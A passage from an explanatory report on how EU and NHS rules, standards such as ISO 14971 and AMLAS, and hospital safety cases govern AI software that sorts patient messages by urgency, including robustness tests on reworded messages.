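MedTech Europe argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a company making AI software for cancer pathology must already prove clinical validity and monitor its product under the MDR, so a second procedure would add no meaningful safety check. Health Action International replies in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices in Section B would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. In September, the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the device reform might remove devices from the AI Act. Both trade associations have money at stake, since MedTech Europe's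 members pay for assessments and the TÜV-Verband's members carry them out.

Whether patients would lose protection depends on what replaces Articles 9 and 15. When machinery moved, the July regulation obliged the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A similar obligation for devices would address much of the criticism. Without one, the explicit duty to deal with adversarial inputs would disappear.

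Looser classification could have the same effect less visibly. If a revised Rule 11 put a sorter in Class I, the sorter would no longer need a third-party assessment and so would no longer count as high-risk through the product route.

Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council reached its position on 8 December 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband welcomed some of the Council's changes but warned of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, the current MDR applies and devices remain in Section A.

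### What the international standards add

ISO 14971 is the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer that follows the European edition benefits from a legal presumption that it meets the MDR requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates each risk, reduces it, judges what remains, and keeps checking after sale. A common way to estimate the probability of harm under the standard is

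> probability of harm = P1 × P2

where P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the chance that it then leads to harm. In the earlier worked example, P1 is 0.00014 (14 uncaught misses in 100,000 messages) and P2 is 0.1.

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify those criteria. The MDR is stricter in requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so they can't leave a wording fault in place merely because fixing it is expensive. The example grid for the two NHS standards, however, allows cost to be considered for lower risks.

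AAMI 34971, a companion guide from the American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI, gives guidance on applying the ISO process to machine learning but adds no pass mark. It covers hazards that engineers used to conventional devices might overlook, such as biased or badly managed data, users who trust the output too much, and models that change after release. A supplier could use it to add "few training messages come from patients who play down symptoms" to its hazard log as a cause of under-triage.

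Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in 2025. Several address faults in the studies described earlier. Training and test data should be independent, which would rule out near-copies of the same lung-disease text in both. Reference labels should be fit for purpose. Developers should test the device under clinically relevant conditions and assess how clinicians and the software perform together, not just how the model performs alone.

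The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act on subjects including risk management, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the postponement gives them more time. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, suppliers that follow it can presume that they meet the parts of the Act it covers. An existing international series, ISO/IEC 24029, describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, including mathematical proofs like those behind certified robustness, but lets users decide what level of robustness to require.

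### Whether to fix a number

None of the EU laws or published standards described here sets a numerical robustness threshold for text triage or requires a particular perturbation test. The AI Act standards could still prescribe a method, but they have to cover systems as different as credit scoring and triage, so they seem unlikely to set a limit on missed heart attacks.

EU rules on laboratory tests offer a precedent for fixed numbers. A manufacturer of a first-line HIV antibody test must try it on at least 400 samples positive for HIV-1 and 100 positive for HIV-2, and the test must detect them all. By the rule of three, detecting all 500 puts the true miss rate below about 0.6%. A similar rule for triage would let hospitals compare products and stop suppliers from choosing a lenient limit. It would help small practices most, since they have nobody who can judge whether a supplier's 5% limit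 is strict enough.

The comparison fails because laboratories can establish whether a blood sample contains HIV antibodies, while clinicians often disagree about urgency. A limit on a model's miss rate would also ignore the safeguards around the model, which affect how many patients are harmed. If the rewordings used for testing were fixed, suppliers would soon train their models to ignore the phrases on the list, such as "no rush", and could leave others, such as "sorry to bother you", untested.

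A limit on changed labels could favour the more dangerous product. Suppose a rule allows rewording to change no more than 5% of labels on urgent messages. One model misses 30 of 100 urgent messages and misses the same 30 after rewording, so it passes. Another misses 2 of the originals and 8 of the reworded versions, so at least 6% of its labels change and it fails, although it misses far fewer urgent messages. To avoid this, the rule would have to limit missed urgent messages in both the original and reworded versions. It would also have to limit false alarms, so that a supplier could not pass by labelling everything urgent.

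Standardising the method first makes more sense. Regulators could fix the minimum number of urgent cases, require clinicians to check that each reworded message is as urgent as the original, and keep some test messages secret. Suppliers would still set their own limits, as Article 9 envisages, but assessors could compare them. A fixed limit would be easiest to defend for the few conditions on which clinicians hardly disagree, such as a stroke with sudden facial droop and slurred speech.

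## How suppliers and hospitals build and check the safety case

Regulators mostly let suppliers set their own limits on missed urgent messages. A hospital or GP practice that buys a message sorter therefore has to judge whether the supplier's limit is strict enough and whether the supplier's tests show that the sorter stays within it. The buyer relies largely on the supplier's clinical safety case for both judgements.

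### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the sorter misses at most 5% of urgent messages". The argument explains why evidence, such as a test result, supports the claim. Weak cases tend to fail in the argument. High overall accuracy, for example, is evidence, but it does not support the claim about urgent messages.

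Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, and smaller claims branch off below it until each branch ends in a piece of evidence. Boxes at the side hold the context, the assumptions and the reasons for arguing in this way. For a triage tool, one box might contain "staff open the routine queue before closing", which a reader can check.

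### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building this kind of argument about a machine learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages and provide a template argument for each. Despite the name, several of their examples are medical decision support. For a message sorter, the stages would go roughly as follows:

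1. **Scoping.** The developer starts with a safety requirement for the whole service, such as "a clinician deals with every urgent request the same day", and works out the sorter's share of it. Other safeguards can reduce that share, but the developer has to allow for staff who trust the label too much.
2. **Safety requirements.** The developer turns the sorter's share into something measurable, such as "misses at most 5% of urgent messages in ordinary wording and 15% in difficult wording".
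3. **Data.** The developer decides what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then assembles separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** The developer trains the model, chooses the threshold for "urgent" and records the reasons.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on messages that the developers have never seen.
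6. **Deployment.** The developer connects the model to the real service, tests it there, plans a response to each wrong output it can predict, and monitors whether its assumptions still hold. The stage starts again with every update.

Tests on wording enter the safety case at the second stage. AMLAS always calls for a robustness requirement as well as a performance requirement, and both must concern the outputs that could cause harm. DCB0129, the NHS standard for suppliers, has no such rule. Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing the ways inputs vary and then checking that the data and the tests cover each of them. A supplier that listed "patient plays down symptoms" would then have to collect such messages and report results for them.

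In one example from the guidance, software sorts eye patients into four levels of urgency. It labelled urgent cases "routine" 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times. But specialists vary, so "no worse than a clinician" is a vague limit unless the supplier specifies which clinicians. In another eye study that the guidance cites, a model's errors fell by 30% when specialists settled disputed reference labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. A triage supplier should therefore report how it settled its labels.

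Hawkins and colleagues also want mathematical proofs to be stated in terms that users understand. A proof that a network tolerates tiny changes in pixel values gives little information about how it copes with rain. Certificates based on the number of changed words have the same weakness in triage.

The method suits purpose-built classifiers better than language models. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with traditional components, not generative AI. A supplier that builds on another company's language model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it can do little of stages 3 and 4 and must rely more on verification and monitoring. The paper also leaves open how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, which a triage supplier needs to know.

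Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined the method's use in healthcare in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, with contributors from NHS Digital, York and two companies. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* fills some of the gaps. It warns that a model that scores well overall can still be unsafe, because it may have seen too few examples of rare conditions to recognise them. It also recommends involving clinicians from the first stage and adding a requirement about data drift, the gradual change in incoming messages away from those used in training.

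Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire alerts. These projects show that people can follow the method, but not that it prevents harm. Paterson and colleagues do describe one useful result from a prostate cancer tool already in clinical use. Monitoring revealed that the software correctly detected cancer but marked too little of it on the tissue map, a hazard nobody had listed at the design stage. The team then went back to its original hazard analysis.

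### One hazard, worked through

Suppose eight practices share a sorter and receive 100,000 messages a year between them. At the rates in the earlier worked example, 1,000 of those messages are urgent and the sorter misses 70 of them. One in ten misses leads to serious harm if nobody catches it, and in this example each serious harm is a death. The fields are simplified from those in the hazard log of the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which covers data sent from the NHS 111 service to other providers.

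| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Urgent request labelled "routine" because of how the patient wrote it |
| Causes | The patient plays down the symptoms or offers a harmless explanation; the training archive has few such messages; the patient misspells words or writes in a second language; an update changes the model's response to a phrase |
| Effect | No clinician deals with the message the same day, and the patient dies of a heart attack at home |
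| Risk without safeguards | Likelihood very high, severity major, score 5 |
| Existing safeguards | A receptionist skims the routine queue before closing; an automatic reply explains when to call an ambulance |
| Risk with existing safeguards | Likelihood high, severity major, score 4 |
| Added safeguards | Fixed red-flag rules ahead of the model; a clinician reads every "routine" message the same day |
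| Remaining risk | Likelihood low, severity major, score 3 |
| Assumptions | Staff finish reading the queue before closing, even when colleagues are away; the supplier gives notice of every model update |
| Who is responsible | The supplier for the rules and the tests on wording, the practices for reading the queue |

Likelihood means the chance of at least one death in a year across all eight practices. Without safeguards, the 70 misses would lead to seven deaths a year on average, so at least one death is almost certain. The existing safeguards catch 80% of the misses, which leaves 1.4 expected deaths and a 75% chance of at least one. At a score of 4, the practices must add safeguards. If the rules catch half of the misses and staff then catch 95% of the remaining 35, expected deaths fall to 0.175 and the chance of at least one falls to 16%. The catch rates are invented, and the entry would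 need evidence for both. Even then, the practices would have to show that reducing the risk further is impractical.

Scores in real hazard logs need checking too. The 111 log gives one hazard with low likelihood and major severity a score of 2, but the example grid in the NHS guidance gives 3. That one-point difference would make it much easier to accept the remaining risk in the table above. The log also scores the same combination of medium likelihood and considerable severity as 3 for two hazards and 4 for another. All eight hazards end with a score of 1 or 2, and all are transferred in the comments to suppliers or NHS bodies. Transferring them is reasonable for a data standard that other organisations have to build into their products, but a reader has to check those organisations' safety cases to learn whether anybody controlled the hazards.

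### The argument beneath the entry

The main claim for this hazard is that, at these eight practices, the risk of a patient's wording delaying urgent care is as low as practical. Five smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test messages have the right labels and resemble what patients write | Clinicians rate original and reworded messages without knowing which is which | Patients will write in ways that nobody thought to test, or leave out the main symptom |
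| 2. The sorter misses at most 5% of urgent messages in ordinary wording and 15% in difficult wording | Miss rates with confidence intervals, on messages from separate patients | With few urgent cases, the intervals are wide |
| 3. The supplier has looked for the most damaging wordings and dealt with those it found | A worst-case search that starts from urgent messages and stops only when the label becomes less urgent | The search may have overlooked some, and it cannot show how often patients use them |
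| 4. The rules catch half of the misses, and staff catch 95% of the rest in time | A test of the rules on known misses, and a user study with planted wrong labels | Staff may read more carefully during a study than six months later |
| 5. Claims 1 to 4 stay true | Live monitoring with audit samples, and a repeat of the tests after every update | A sample finds few misses, so a rise could go unnoticed |

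If the first claim fails, the miss rate on difficult wording means little. The clinicians' check should therefore include some unchanged messages. Two clinicians will sometimes disagree about the same text, and without these messages the supplier would attribute all of their disagreement to the rewording.

A worst-case search supports only the third claim, so its success rate should not appear in the second. Any failing version that a clinician confirms as urgent belongs among the causes in the hazard log.

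The fourth claim is the easiest to overstate. If the practices plant 40 urgent messages with "routine" labels and staff catch 38, the catch rate is 95%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. If the true rate were 83%, the chance of at least one death in a year would be about 45% instead of 16%, and the score of 3 would be hard to defend. To show that they miss fewer than 5%, staff would have to catch all of about 60 planted messages.

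### Safeguards and the work they create

In the example, the sorter labels about 98,000 messages "routine" and 2,000 "urgent", of which 1,070 are false alarms. The table shows how much work four safeguards would add across the eight practices in a year, assuming that reading a message takes one minute, or 30 seconds when a clinician reads the whole routine queue.

| Safeguard | Mechanism | Evidence | Extra work in a year |
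|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag rules | Any message that matches a fixed list goes to a clinician, whatever the model's label | Indirect: the few prospective primary care studies tested rule-based tools but did not track harm | 83 hours, if the rules match 5,000 messages |
| Most urgent label across rewordings | The model labels the original and four rewordings, and the most urgent label counts | Indirect: voting across altered copies protects classifiers in laboratory tests | 400,000 model runs and up to 70 hours on false alarms |
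| Same-day review of "routine" labels | A clinician reads every message in the routine queue | Mixed: clinicians catch errors but often accept wrong advice | 817 hours |
| Audit sample | A clinician reads a random 5% of the routine queue | Sampling theory: it measures the miss rate but protects few patients | 82 hours |

Fixed rules are easy to inspect, and "no rush" has no effect on them. A rule that looks for "chest" near "tight" would catch the running example but miss "tihgt" and "a weight on my ribs". It might also send "my chest isn't tight any more" to a clinician unnecessarily. The supplier can run the rules on urgent messages that the model missed and count how many they catch.

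Comparing rewordings helps only with misses that depend on the wording. In the example, these are about 20 of the 70 misses, and the model would have missed the other 50 in ordinary wording too. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for a self-driving car, which decides by majority across camera frames whether a pedestrian is present. A majority is less suitable for triage, because most rewordings of the chest message might keep "no rush" and agree on the wrong label. Acting on the most urgent label is more cautious but adds false alarms, up to 4,200 if the errors on the five versions are independent. The rewording program can also change the facts, as it did in some of the vignettes described earlier.

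A same-day review could catch the most misses, including those unrelated to wording. It takes about 25 minutes per practice each working day, which may use up most of the time the sorter saves. The review also gets harder to do well as the sorter improves. *First, do NOHARM* points out that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors without noticing them. Hiding the label until the clinician has chosen an urgency would help, but it would slow the work.

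The audit sample would find three or four missed messages a year, usually too late to help those patients. It is meant to support the fifth claim, but it is weak evidence even for that, because if the clinician found three, the true total could be anywhere from about 12 to 175. Feier and colleagues found that their automated grader gave too much credit to answers whose sympathetic tone hid a missing safety step, so a language model may not be a safe replacement for the clinician who reads the sample. Most of the human reviewers' corrections were in safety-critical cases, including chest pain.

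### What buyers ask suppliers for

NHS England tells buyers not to adopt a product that fails the safety standards, and suggests using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria to help with procurement. Buyers are entitled to see the supplier's safety case report. AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* advises them to look in it for "transferred" controls, safeguards the supplier expects the buyer to provide. These can be extensive. Harris's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2020) spends several pages on external controls for an NHS interface that connects triage software to other systems, and warns that patients and non-clinical staff are less likely to notice inappropriate advice. iPLATO's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2025), which covers a commercial triage product among others, has an appendix of suggested mitigations for healthcare organisations.

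The right to see the report does not extend to a medical device that is pure software and works outside any health IT system, as a public chatbot might, because the two NHS standards do not cover it. Its supplier still has an ISO 14971 risk file but does not have to share it. The supplier only has to state the remaining risks in the instructions or labelling.

Products in NHS England's buying catalogue for GP practices also go through a central check. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, in force since July 2026, a supplier must submit its risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log, and the clinical safety group reviews them before the product is released. The group may also ask to watch the product in use. It does not assess whether the supplier has judged the product's medical device status correctly, so a sorter wrongly declared exempt could pass.

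The buyer's safety case should build on the supplier's. NHS England's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) covers a hub in Kent that handles online requests for several practices. It refers to the supplier's safety report and hazard log, the hub's operating procedure and an incident reporting form. A practice starting from scratch can use the generic hazard log in NHS England's *Clinical Safety documentation*, which NHS England offers for reference only.

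In the United States, the main advice for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a tool and evaluated bias, and whether they can validate it locally. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) adds requests for bias data and model cards, which are short fact sheets on a model's purpose, data and performance. The law firm Hooper Lundy also lists the vendor's willingness to refine the tool after deployment.

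Three English documents set out what suppliers must provide or buyers should ask for: NHS England's supplier requirements, its advice to buyers, and the AI and Digital Regulations Service's guide. None of them mentions tests on reworded text. The American questions about validation and bias are broad enough to include such tests, but a supplier could answer them with a single accuracy figure. A buyer therefore has to ask directly what the miss rate on urgent messages was before and after rewording, how many different patients those messages came from, and who checked that the reworded messages were still urgent.

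### Local tests and contract terms

Under the American guidance, hospitals should also test tools on local data. The quickest way is to run the sorter on past messages. A year's archive from the eight practices holds about 1,000 urgent messages, but the staff who labelled it may have missed some.

Silent running, or shadow deployment, avoids that problem if clinicians record the urgency of each live message as they deal with it. Two months at the eight practices would produce about 167 urgent messages, 33 of them with difficult wording. If the sorter missed five of those 33, its true miss rate on difficult wording could be roughly 5% to 30%. Two months is therefore long enough to reveal a very bad sorter but not to confirm that a sorter meets the 15% limit.

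Test results also no longer apply when the model changes. NHS Digital advises suppliers and buyers to agree in advance how they will make changes and who is responsible for keeping the product safe. It also advises buyers to ask for clear evidence if a supplier says it can monitor the product without their help. Any contract clause requiring notice of updates should cover changes to the prompt and to another company's model inside the product. The contract could also require the supplier to rerun the clinician-checked messages and report the result for each one, because two versions can miss the same number of messages but from different patients. The supplier should keep the old version in case the practices need to go back to it or an investigator needs it.

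### Confirmation bias and paperwork

People who write safety cases usually work for the company that wants to sell the product or the organisation that wants to use it. Because their job is to show that the triage system is safe, they may test it with easy rewordings, stop looking for failures after one clean result, and lower a likelihood score because a safeguard exists on paper. A polished document can then make everyone less likely to look for faults.

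Following AMLAS also takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, a safety case for an emergency braking system, notes that AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence for one machine learning component. A small supplier may fill in the templates without thinking much about patients.

Supporters reply that people make these judgements anyway, and that writing them down lets others see them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation's view that a safety case exposes hidden assumptions and makes the evidence easier to question. On paperwork, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, which applies AMLAS to a sepsis tool, argues that safety should not be a "post hoc bolt-on activity". According to Paterson and colleagues, the hard part of that project was getting clinicians, developers and safety engineers to agree on which treatments would be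 unsafe. A team would have to reach that agreement even if it wrote no safety case.

The replies are convincing only if somebody questions the document. Independent verification helps, as do pass marks that the supplier sets before testing. A practice could also ask a second clinician to argue that the hazard will still kill somebody, and require the author to answer. None of these publications compares patient harm with and without safety cases, so their benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

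### How well hospitals comply

NHS organisations often have no safety case for the digital health technology they use. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. The 178 that gave figures reported 14,747 deployments of digital health technology. Among deployments whose assurance status was reported, 17.3% had both the supplier's and the local safety case report, and 70.1% had neither. At the median organisation, about a quarter of deployments had both.

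Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance. They appear to have applied the 70.1% to all 14,747 deployments, although the organisations that supplied enough data to calculate full compliance had only 9,292 between them. Organisations also counted differently, and three hospital trusts reported only three technologies each, but the shortfall is far too large for differences in counting to explain. A missing document does not prove that a product is unsafe, and most of these products are probably not AI. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust (2026) reported a similar shortfall in its own response to a request, with both reports for 11 of about 135 systems.

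Lack of time is one reason. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release on a follow-up analysis by the same researchers, reports that the average hospital trust has 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. With an average of 107 deployments per trust, each officer covers about 80, and many also have other duties. The researchers also blame poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective assurance processes. Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK*, a sponsored article, reports that safety officers raised similar problems in a 2024 survey.

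The survey did not include general practices, so nobody knows how many of them have a safety case for the software that sorts their messages. Practices are smaller than hospital trusts and have less access to safety officers. The researchers propose assessing products centrally and managing risk locally, which would suit message sorters. A central team could test each sorter on reworded messages once for all practices, while each practice checked how quickly its own staff read messages in the routine queue.
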